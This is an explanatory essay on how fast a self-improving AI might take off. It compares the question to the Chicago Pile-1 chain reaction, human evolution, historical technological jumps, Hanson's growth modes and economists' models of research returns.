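Lecture notes from West Texas A&M University give this relationship as a formula. If τ is the average time between a neutron's release and its absorption, the number of neutrons after a time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^((k − 1)*t*/τ)

and the doubling time is 0.693 τ / (k − 1). In a reactor that uses a material such as graphite to slow its neutrons, τ is about a thousandth of a second. At k = 1.0006 the Chicago pile should therefore have doubled in about 1.2 seconds. It actually took at least fifty times as long.

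When a nucleus splits, it releases prompt neutrons almost at once, and its radioactive fragments release a few delayed neutrons some time afterwards. By Yudkowsky's figures, a hundred fissions of uranium-235 release about 242 prompt neutrons and 1.58 delayed ones, and the delayed neutrons take ten seconds on average to appear.

Delayed neutrons are about 0.65 percent of the total. They still dominate the average lifetime because they take ten seconds to appear, while a prompt neutron lives for a thousandth of a second. They add about 0.065 seconds to the average, 65 times the life of a prompt neutron.

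| Assumption, with k = 1.0006 | Average generation time | Doubling time | Time for 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed neutrons included, Yudkowsky's rounded average | 0.1 s | 1.9 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Delayed neutrons included, without his rounding | 0.065 s | 75 seconds | 17.5 minutes |
| All neutrons prompt, West Texas A&M's lifetime | 0.001 s | 1.2 seconds | 16 seconds |
| All neutrons prompt, Yudkowsky's lifetime | 0.0001 s | 0.12 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

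Yudkowsky's result for an all-prompt pile is ten times as fast as the other result because he assumed a shorter neutron lifetime. The longer lifetime suits the Chicago pile better because its neutrons had to travel through graphite. The calculation without his rounding also comes closer to the doubling time in Fermi's report.

Even at the slower of the two prompt rates, the pile would have been very hard to manage. Its power would have risen from half a watt to about 8 kilowatts after 16 seconds and 134 megawatts after 32, if nothing had broken or melted first.

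At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction, because they caused only about 0.994 new fissions per fission. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived.

But once k is about 0.65 percent above 1, a point physicists call prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without waiting for the delayed ones. In the lecture notes' example, k is 1.01 and the generation time is a thousandth of a second, so the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold in one second.

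### Slow steps in AI development

The Chicago pile supports Yudkowsky's point that the speed of research does not determine the speed of the result. The years physicists spent purifying graphite would not have helped anyone predict how quickly the reaction would double. But the speed of a typical neutron would also have been a poor guide, because it would have suggested a doubling time of about a second.

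Yudkowsky used the term "prompt critical" as a metaphor for an unsafe AI that improves itself as fast as it can. He did not say what might correspond to the delayed neutrons. Slow steps in AI development could, though this is an inference beyond anything he or Fermi wrote. Examples are long training runs, experiments that take weeks, making new chips, and decisions that people insist on making themselves.

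Suppose each improvement to an AI leads to further improvements of two kinds. Quick ones, such as a better tool, take a day, and slow ones, which require a new training run, take six months. If each improvement leads on average to 0.7 quick ones and 0.4 slow ones, the total is 1.1 and the process grows. But the quick improvements would die out on their own, so progress depends on the training runs, and the rate of improvement doubles only about every fifteen months.

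If the AI gets better at finding quick improvements while the slow ones stay the same, growth speeds up sharply. When each improvement leads to an average of 0.95 quick ones, the doubling time falls to a little over two months. At 1.05, it falls to about two weeks. The training runs still take six months, but they hardly affect the doubling time because the quick improvements can now sustain the growth by themselves.

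The comparison can therefore support either side. If AI cannot improve much without slow steps, those steps will limit its speed even if everything else is instant. If the fast part of the loop can sustain itself, slow steps elsewhere will not prevent a fast takeoff. People who expect a slow takeoff need to show that the slow steps are indispensable, not just slow.

The share of delayed neutrons is a fixed property of uranium fuel, but the slow steps in AI research could be shortened. An AI that had to wait six months for a training run would have a strong reason to look for a method that took six days. However, slow steps may contribute far more to AI progress than the 0.65 percent that delayed neutrons contribute in uranium. Current models get most of their ability from training, so the fast part of the loop might be far from sustaining itself. People can also add slow steps on purpose,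 for example by requiring weeks of tests before a company uses a new model for research.

### Transistor speed and model speed

Yudkowsky compared the speed of nuclear interactions to that of transistors, which switch far faster than neurons fire. But an AI needs a great many transistor operations, often one after another, before it does anything useful.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives timings for the steps in a language model's computation. The clock in a modern AI chip ticks about once every nanosecond, and fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. Most of the model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. On Nvidia's A100 chip, even the smallest grid multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.

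A large model might need 200 of these multiplications in sequence to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. This forward pass takes about 20 milliseconds, during which the clock ticks about 20 million times. At that rate, the model produces about 50 tokens a second, which according to the essay is not far from the speed at which people read.

This is an old estimate for particular chips, and smaller models or different hardware can be faster. But a system a hundred times as fast would still need 0.2 milliseconds per token, or 200,000 clock ticks. The essay also notes that a chip can work on many requests at once. This lets a company run many copies of a model, but it doesn't make any single copy run faster.

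In the discussion below the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips replied that this slowness comes from how people build the hardware. He calculated that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times as fast as the brain. It would also need about 310,000 times as much silicon. The essay's author objected that a machine of that size might still be slow, because signals can cross it no faster than light. So Yudkowsky's million-fold speed-up may be possible in principle, but it does not follow from the speed of today's transistors.

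The time to produce one token is only a small part of a self-improving AI's generation time. At 50 tokens a second, a model that needs 10,000 tokens to think of an experiment takes more than three minutes. The experiment may then take a day, and a full training run may take months. The pile also ran much more slowly than its fastest step, because a nucleus splits almost instantly but the neutrons then have to travel, and some of them appear seconds later.

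### Discoveries that get harder to find

The power of Fermi's pile could double many times without the pile running short of fuel. At half a watt it split about 16 billion atoms a second, and at that rate it would have taken more than ten million years to use up 1 percent of its uranium-235. Atoms did not get harder to split as the reaction grew, so k, the average number of new fissions each fission caused, stayed the same.

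Research may not work like this, because people tend to make the easiest discoveries first. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay that criticises the comparison, argues that a self-improving AI would do the same. It also argues that an AI has many parts, so a great improvement to one may do little for the whole. Each improvement might therefore lead to 1.5 others at first, but to fewer than one once the AI had made the easy ones. Progress would then fade after an initial burst.

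The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the process would die out completely below the threshold. People without a flash of insight can still solve a problem by working through the possibilities, and an AI could too. Progress would then be slower but would not stop.

The essay's most basic objection is that AI's time scale cannot be inferred from the pile. The essay's own estimate assumes that AI matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research, and then does one year's worth of research per year. At that rate, AI would need more than half a century to double the quality of its software. But this result depends on measuring quality in years of research, so that doubling quality takes twice as many total years. AI could become far more capable in much less than another 80 years of research. The estimate also assumes that the AI's hardware does not improve and that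 the AI works no faster than the researchers it has just matched.

The pile's chain reaction was in one respect milder than the intelligence explosion Good described. Its neutrons did not get better at splitting atoms as they multiplied, and their number doubled at a constant rate. As AI gets better at research, each improvement could lead to more new ones, or the time between improvements could fall. We would need evidence about AI research, which the pile can't provide, to tell whether this outweighs the growing difficulty of discoveries.

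### What Fermi knew in advance

Yudkowsky tells the story of the pile again, with Nate Soares, in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This time they focus mainly on why nothing went wrong.

By today's standards the experiment was reckless. The team built the reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in a large city, with no concrete containment building. Arthur Compton, the professor in charge, did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have had to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Chicago was safe because Fermi understood the reaction. He knew about delayed neutrons and the threshold for prompt criticality, and he stopped at a multiplication factor of 1.0006.

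They admit he could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 was three times as powerful as its designers expected, because one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel reacted when they thought it would not. If some unknown effect had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the number of neutrons in the Chicago pile grew, nobody could have put the emergency cadmium in fast enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile. This is fair, at least for self-improvement. Fermi could measure a quantity each morning and knew from theory the value at which the reaction would run away. Researchers can measure how well an AI writes code or how much time it saves them, but nobody has shown how to use such figures to calculate the average number of further improvements that each improvement causes, or established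 that there is a single threshold.

If AI did behave like the pile, there would be some warning. Below the threshold, AI's help would multiply the output of human researchers by 1 / (1 − k). They would get twice as much done at k = 0.5 and ten times as much at k = 0.9. This fits Christiano's expectation that people would see research speed up before any takeoff. But the warning might be short. Fermi's nightly readings suggest that the pile went from 51 layers to 57 in about two days, and a company rapidly adding computing power might also make the equivalent increase in k quickly.

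Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a world in which people stack the bricks without understanding them. One character warns that self-heating bricks probably have a threshold beyond which they explode. A second replies that every such process has a limit, and that scientists cannot agree where the threshold is. The first answers that the limit may be very high, and that expert disagreement about a possible explosion is a reason to stop adding bricks.

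These are good answers to someone who accepts that there may be an explosion and wants to carry on anyway, but they do less to show that AI would improve explosively. The cautious character in the dialogue seems right because readers already know that uranium has a threshold. In a similar dialogue about a pile of ordinary bricks, the same character would look foolish. People disagree about whether AI has such a threshold.

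## What human evolution and past technologies show

No AI has yet gone through a takeoff, so the two sides have argued about earlier processes that might resemble one, mostly human evolution, sudden advances in technology and the growth of the world economy.

### The argument from human evolution

Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are about four times as large, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. From this, Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that fairly modest changes to a brain can bring very large gains in ability. He also argued that these improvements did not become much harder to find as brains got better.

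Yudkowsky's evidence includes the timing of human evolution. By his figures, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans that walked upright, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If improvements had become ten times as hard to find, the later stage should have taken far longer than the earlier one. He granted that three named fossils are arbitrary markers, but he also took brain sizes, tools and campfires as signs that progress was steady or accelerated slightly.

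He supported this with standard results from genetics. Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by chance. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage of *s* in a population of *N*, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*, and this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance and needs about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if each improvement to the brain had helped much less than the one before, brain evolution should have nearly stopped.

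The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a more efficient design could have let human ancestors do the same thinking with less brain tissue and less food. Their brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concluded that better brain design had made additional brain tissue more valuable.

Natural selection works blindly, and it did not become a better designer as brains improved, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would. Yudkowsky reasoned that if steady pressure from natural selection was enough to produce steady gains, a mind that applied its growing ability to its own design should improve faster and faster. He expected most such minds either to get stuck early or to start improving very rapidly, with few in between.

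This argument is about how much improvement a given amount of effort brings, and it does not show how long takeoff would last. But evolution is another example of a slow search with a fast result. Animals had brains for more than 500 million years before humans began farming, and people then went from the first farms to nuclear reactors in about 10,000 years.

### Culture, earlier selection and luck

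Much of what humans can do comes from culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations. A person who grew up alone on an island would not invent the nuclear reactor. Humans also far outnumber chimpanzees, so there are more individuals to add knowledge. If language made this accumulation possible, it may have been a one-time gain that an AI could not repeat by improving its own design.

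Yudkowsky considered this reply through several rounds of argument. He thought individual intelligence must matter too, because chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. He also suspected that humans are only slightly past the threshold. People share knowledge through slow speech and writing, and every child spends years learning what adults already know, whereas an AI could copy everything it knows into another machine.

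But the first bit of knowledge sharing may matter more than all later increases. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a thousand beings that pass on 1 percent of their knowledge outdo a hundred million that pass on none. A thousand that pass on everything might still do worse than a hundred million that pass on 1 percent. He answered that the printing press, which came long after people could first share knowledge, seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had.

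Brains and culture developed together, so we cannot tell from the human record how much each contributed. Current AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they have already received much of the gain from culture. Their remaining advantage is that they can copy and combine knowledge more efficiently than people can, and human evolution is little guide to how much that is worth.

Another reply is that natural selection had not favoured technological skill before. Chimpanzees live well enough without inventing things. Many easy improvements may therefore have been available when selection began to favour invention. A car maker that has never tried to reduce fuel consumption can similarly cut it a lot in its first year of trying, but rivals that have tried for decades cannot expect the same. AI companies already work hard to make their systems useful, which is one reason Christiano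 expects progress to be continuous.

Yudkowsky agreed that selection for intelligence had probably intensified among human ancestors. He said this would mean that humans were far ahead of chimpanzees because their brains had gone through many more improvements, each worth about as much as before. This partly gives up the claim that small changes had huge effects, but keeps the claim that improvements did not get harder to find. It doesn't fully answer the reply, because if a large stock of easy improvements had built up, we would also expect steady gains until the stock ran low.

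He also admitted an exception to his genetic argument. If early humans strongly preferred the cleverest mates, someone only slightly cleverer could have had many more children, so mutations would have spread quickly even if they did little for intelligence. An AI working on its own design would not get this extra benefit from small gains in intelligence.

The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, since people can look back on the evolution of intelligence only on a planet where it happened, and it might be extremely rare elsewhere. Drawing on work by Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, Yudkowsky compared this to a crowd of people who each have five hours to pick five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others take a hundred, so nearly everyone fails. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones, so nobody could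 tell from their times which locks were harder.

Luck could therefore hide how hard it was for life or complex cells to arise. But if evolution had several steps this hard, they should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history, and the few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are too short for one of them. That suggests this last step was probably about as easy as it looks, though the reasoning relies on disputed assumptions about what we can infer from our own existence.

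### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, is the most systematic attempt to find out how common sudden technological jumps are. The researchers looked for inventions that people thought had caused a jump, chose measures such as speed or height, and collected historical data. They compared each new record with an extrapolation of the earlier trend.

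AI Impacts measured jumps in technology by how many years ahead of the earlier trend they came. For example, say a technology improves by two units a year and its last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new device that reaches 800 makes 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred as large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

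Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Twelve of the trends, or 32 percent, had at least one such jump.

| What AI Impacts measured | Event | Years of earlier progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the tallest structure | Eiffel Tower, 1889 | about 10,000 |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 |
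| Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 |
| Share of images a program labels wrongly | AlexNet, a neural network, 2012 | under 10 |
| Rating of the best chess program | None between 1984 and 2018 | under 10 |

The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32 percent is a rough upper limit for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8 percent. Large jumps are uncommon, but not rare enough to dismiss the possibility of one in AI.

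The size of a jump can depend heavily on which curve one fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to find in fast-moving fields. If a technology already doubles every year, a sudden eightfold improvement equals only three years of progress, and a ten-year jump would require an improvement of about a thousandfold at once. AI could therefore change very abruptly by most people's standards without registering as a jump in a study like this.

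Some inventions mainly changed the rate of progress. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year soon after the first one. Yet AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress on a linear trend through all the records. A change of rate like this may be a closer comparison for an intelligence explosion than a sudden jump, because the feedback loop is supposed to make later progress faster.

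AI Impacts also sorted its trends by how closely they matched what people wanted from the technology. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends for product features, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six trends for how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Six is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most. The atomic bomb shows how hard it can be to identify those measures.

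### The atomic bomb

Explosives improved slowly for about a thousand years. By weight, even the best chemical explosives released only a few times as much energy as the early ones. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the first atomic bombs then brought about 7,000 years of progress at once, or more than 3,000 years when measured against a different trend. Both figures slightly understate the jump because they are based on the whole weight of the atomic bombs but only the weight of the explosive material in conventional weapons.

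AI Impacts attributes this jump to the huge difference between the energy in atomic nuclei and the energy in chemical bonds, rather than to the chain reaction and its sharp threshold. A chain reaction releases energy quickly, but the energy has to be there already. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI could pass a threshold and still gain little if there were not much room for improvement beyond it.

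The picture changes if one asks how much energy a dollar bought.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, including the cost of development | $111,000 |
| Planned US weapons, 2013 | $400 |

On these estimates, the first atomic bombs delivered no more energy per dollar than conventional explosives, but the evidence is thin. The cost of building one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot before take-off what his bomb had cost, and the pilot guessed $25 million. The figures for chemical explosives leave out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, which makes those weapons look cheaper than they were. AI Impacts did not have enough earlier prices to measure a trend, and concludes only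 that the atomic bomb was not clearly an improvement in energy per dollar.

Katja Grace, who led much of this research, pointed out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015) that energy per dollar is the better measure if the aim is to explode things cheaply rather than with a light bomb. She guessed that progress is generally more continuous on measures closer to people's real aims, because people search hard for improvements there and find many small ones.

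She also considered a different explanation, in which projects gradually get cheaper and people start each one when it first becomes worthwhile, so none should suddenly be a huge bargain. She found that this did not fit the bomb, because even physicists generally thought it impossible a few years before it existed, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* likewise argues that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it could.

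Grace then raised a problem with her own measure. A single plane could deliver an atomic bomb, while TNT with the same explosive energy would have needed many planes and crews, which cost much more than the explosives. Matching a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT would take 2,000 flights at ten tons per flight. The cost of attacking a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

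People who see the bomb as a clear discontinuity counter that one can nearly always find a smooth measure afterwards. Nobody before 1945 would have plotted energy per dollar as a warning about nuclear weapons. Measurements of atomic masses, from which physicists could calculate the energy in a nucleus, would have been much more informative than the history of dynamite. For AI, this suggests looking at how much room for improvement there is as well as at past trends, but nobody has a measurement that shows this for intelligence as atomic masses did for nuclear energy.

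The atomic bomb shows that a major technology can jump on one measure of great military importance while staying close to the old level on another. A forecaster who expects AI progress to be continuous would have to choose the measure in advance. For example, the price of an hour of research work might fall smoothly while the hardest problem an AI can solve changes suddenly.

### Hanson's growth modes

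In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, combined estimates of world population and output going back two million years. He found that they fitted a series of three "growth modes". The world economy doubled at a roughly constant rate within each mode, and each new mode was much faster than the one before.

A later essay of his, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gave rounder figures.

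| Mode | Doubling time in the 1998 model | Doubling time in the later essay |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |

The two figures for industry differ because the 1998 model treats the present economy as still in transition. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, but in the model its doubling time would eventually approach 6.3 years.

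If the next growth mode were faster by the same factor as one of the earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks under the 1998 model. The later essay gives a doubling time of a week to a month, but its own figures imply about three weeks to three months (15 years divided by a speed-up of 60 to 250). A week to a month fits better with a starting doubling time of 6.3 years. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year.

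Hanson suggested that machines able to do most human mental work could start such a mode. He had in mind computer copies of human brains, which factories could make far faster than people can raise and educate children. His forecast does not require these machines to become more intelligent. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Within another two years, it might grow a millionfold.

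Hanson's history is evidence against expecting AI to keep to today's pace. A farmer who knew only that output had doubled every 900 years could not have predicted an economy that doubles every 15 years. But the sample is small. The economic data include only two changes of growth mode, and Hanson gets a third by including the growth of animal brains, which he admits is not obviously comparable to economic output.

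Hanson's model is weaker on timing. If the industrial mode had lasted as many doublings as either of the two modes before it, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, depending on which. In a later essay, Hanson wrote that the next mode seemed overdue on this basis, or might come around 2075 if one used the growth of brains instead. The abstract of a later version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

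The same history can look like one continuous acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of output that took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. On this reading, there were no separate modes, and another acceleration would continue an old trend. But the doubling time stopped falling in the twentieth century. It was 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, then rose back to 20 and later to more than 20. Hanson found that a simple curve of continuous acceleration missed the data by 10 percent on average, compared with 1.7 percent for his three modes.

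Even this comparison depends on very uncertain figures. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population estimates, drawn largely from genetic evidence. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had modelled long-run growth wrote that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to an informal argument. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds it unclear how much weight such trends deserve. The trends show that growth has sped up enormously before, but a forecast in weeks is much more precise than the evidence behind it.

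### The 2008 debate about method

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to transform the economy, but in late 2008 they argued on a blog about whether a single AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. They soon found that they also disagreed about how to answer the question. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help it build better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge with costs low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and then offered a real case to test it on.

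In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for people who build computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if tight loops of improvement let small teams take over, this team should have had a good chance. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

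Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also learn from one another. He therefore expected the gains from AI to come from many firms and to spread through the economy, with no firm getting very far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because the loop was not recursive enough, since a better mouse did not improve its inventor's brain. He later made the same point about farming, science and computers, so in his view no past case included the most important step, improving the brain that does the inventing.

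Engelbart is only one example, and a lack of money makes his failure harder to interpret. His example is still a useful warning, because his loop looked powerful on paper. Someone who says that AI is different needs to explain why its loop would be stronger. Saying that AI improves its own mind only begins that explanation, which would also have to cover, for instance, how much each redesign helps with the next.

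Hanson thought people should test ideas on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Anyone can easily invent a concept such as "recursivity" and tell a convincing story with it. If the concept has never helped explain companies, inventions or economies, there is little reason to trust it about superintelligence, where nobody can check the result.

Yudkowsky replied with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. For years, higher inflation had gone together with lower unemployment. When the US central bank tried to exploit this pattern, businesses and workers changed their expectations, and the pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should look for the causes of a trend, because the trend may not hold if those causes change.

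Yudkowsky thought technology trends had the same weakness. He had once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power showed growth continuing at the same pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Chips had doubled in power about every 18 months while human engineers designed them. It would be very odd if engineers who thought a million times as fast still took 18 months.

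This is a good objection to extending a trend after machines take over the work behind it. It is weaker against Hanson, who forecasts that the economy will speed up enormously for this reason. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson considered only a greater number of human-like minds and left out faster, larger and better-designed ones. Hanson answered that a model has to leave things out and that he did not consider these factors negligible. Yudkowsky could say only that they would push growth "way up", not how far.

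They also disagreed about which past events to compare AI with. Psychologists have found that people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they go by last year's date instead of a detailed plan. Hanson wanted to forecast AI from past cases in a similar way, and compared it with farming and industry. Kurzweil compared it with the history of computer chips. Another participant in these discussions grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which, he said, had come true. Yudkowsky pointed out that this year's shopping closely resembles last year's, while AI may differ from the old cases more than they differ from one another. None of these comparisons is safe to rely on, because each person found a different one obvious.

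Yudkowsky's alternative has a similar problem, because two people can choose different causes as easily as different comparisons. A vague enough theory about the hidden "difficulty" of improving intelligence can fit almost any history. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He proposed that people write down exactly how much improvement they think each additional unit of effort, speed or computing power brings, and then reject any formula that doesn't match the past. For example, a formula that requires a hundred times as much hardware for an advance like the one from *Australopithecus* to modern humans would fail, because brains grew only about fourfold.

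## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a very simple formula for how fast an AI improves. He divides the skilled effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimisation power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

If effort doubles while the work becomes three times as hard, progress slows to two-thirds of its earlier pace. Before crossover, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire, but afterward it grows with the AI's ability. Progress then speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty.

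Nobody can observe difficulty directly, so the formula can fit almost any history. Economists and AI researchers have made the formula easier to test by assuming that effort and difficulty change in a regular way as AI improves.

### Growth below, at and above the threshold

Their usual equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is the current level of AI, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that level is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace and is unrelated to a reactor's multiplication factor, which is also written *k*. The exponent *r*, the returns to research, measures how strongly the current level affects the rate of further improvement.

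If *r* is 1, an AI at twice the level improves twice as fast, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast, so percentage growth falls over time. If *r* is above 1, it improves more than twice as fast, and percentage growth keeps rising. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

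| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | the same amount added each year |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | exponential |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | infinite after 41 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | infinite after 24 months |

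Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Researchers typically think the equation would stop fitting before then, just as exponential growth stops describing bacteria when they run out of food. The equation could still be accurate over a very large range of ability.

The equation separates the speed of research, which *k* reflects, from the change in doubling times, which depends on *r*. The two are often confused in the argument about slow research. A field that has always moved at a tenth of another's speed has a smaller *k* but may have the same *r*. In that case, each of its doublings would take ten times as long, but successive doublings would shorten or lengthen in the same proportion as the other field's.

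### Replacing human researchers with AI

Economists usually get *r* from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress. In the form Ord gives, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

For AI research, the symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work a given amount of compute can do.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
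- *δ* is the productivity of each researcher.
- *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate or hinder each other's work. If it is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast.
- *β* is above 0 and reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so percentage growth falls. In Jones's account, technology could keep growing exponentially only because the population producing it also grew exponentially.

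Suppose AI now does all the research. The amount of labour is the compute available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *CA*. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If compute stays fixed, everything in front of *A* is a constant, and

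*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

*r* is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, *r* is 1.3 and growth is singular. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that *β* is 1.2 with *λ* unchanged, *r* is 0.6 and progress slows.

The model fully incorporates the objection that self-improvement is itself research, since AI researchers face the same duplicated work and shortage of easy ideas as people do. Progress can still accelerate because a better algorithm now enlarges the research workforce, which it did not do when the researchers were people.

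The substitution also treats compute only as a way to run AI researchers, although their experiments need compute too. If ten times as many researchers have to share the same chips for experiments, they may not get much more done.

### Estimates from past progress

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI had automated all AI research. They illustrated the condition for this with a hypothetical AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

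If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling needs only three papers and the one after that needs 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Both cases have diminishing returns, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the second pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

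They measure returns by counting how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done on software doubles. They also call this number *r*, but it is different from the exponent, so it is written here as *ρ*. The threshold is the same for both, because *ρ* is above 1 exactly when the exponent is. If researchers never get in each other's way, the exponent is 2 − 1/*ρ*.

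One can estimate *ρ* from the work of human researchers, long before AI takes over. Eth and Davidson drew on estimates from Epoch AI and others:

| Technology | Doublings per doubling of research (*ρ*) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
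| Graphics chips | about 5 |
| Computing hardware in general | about 7 |

They gave most weight to computer vision, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher and is based on comparing a typical improvement of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They also thought the hardware figures might be too high.

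From these they reached a best guess of 1 to 4 for AI software. This included an increase of up to a factor of two for improvements such as fine-tuning or faster inference, which multiply the gains from better training, and plausibly another factor of two for new abilities not included in efficiency figures. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had increasing amounts of compute for experiments, while the model holds compute fixed.

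Those adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values both below and above 1. If researchers never duplicate work, that range corresponds to an exponent between 0 and 1.5, which allows for anything from steady additions to singular growth. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" and that nobody could be confident either way.

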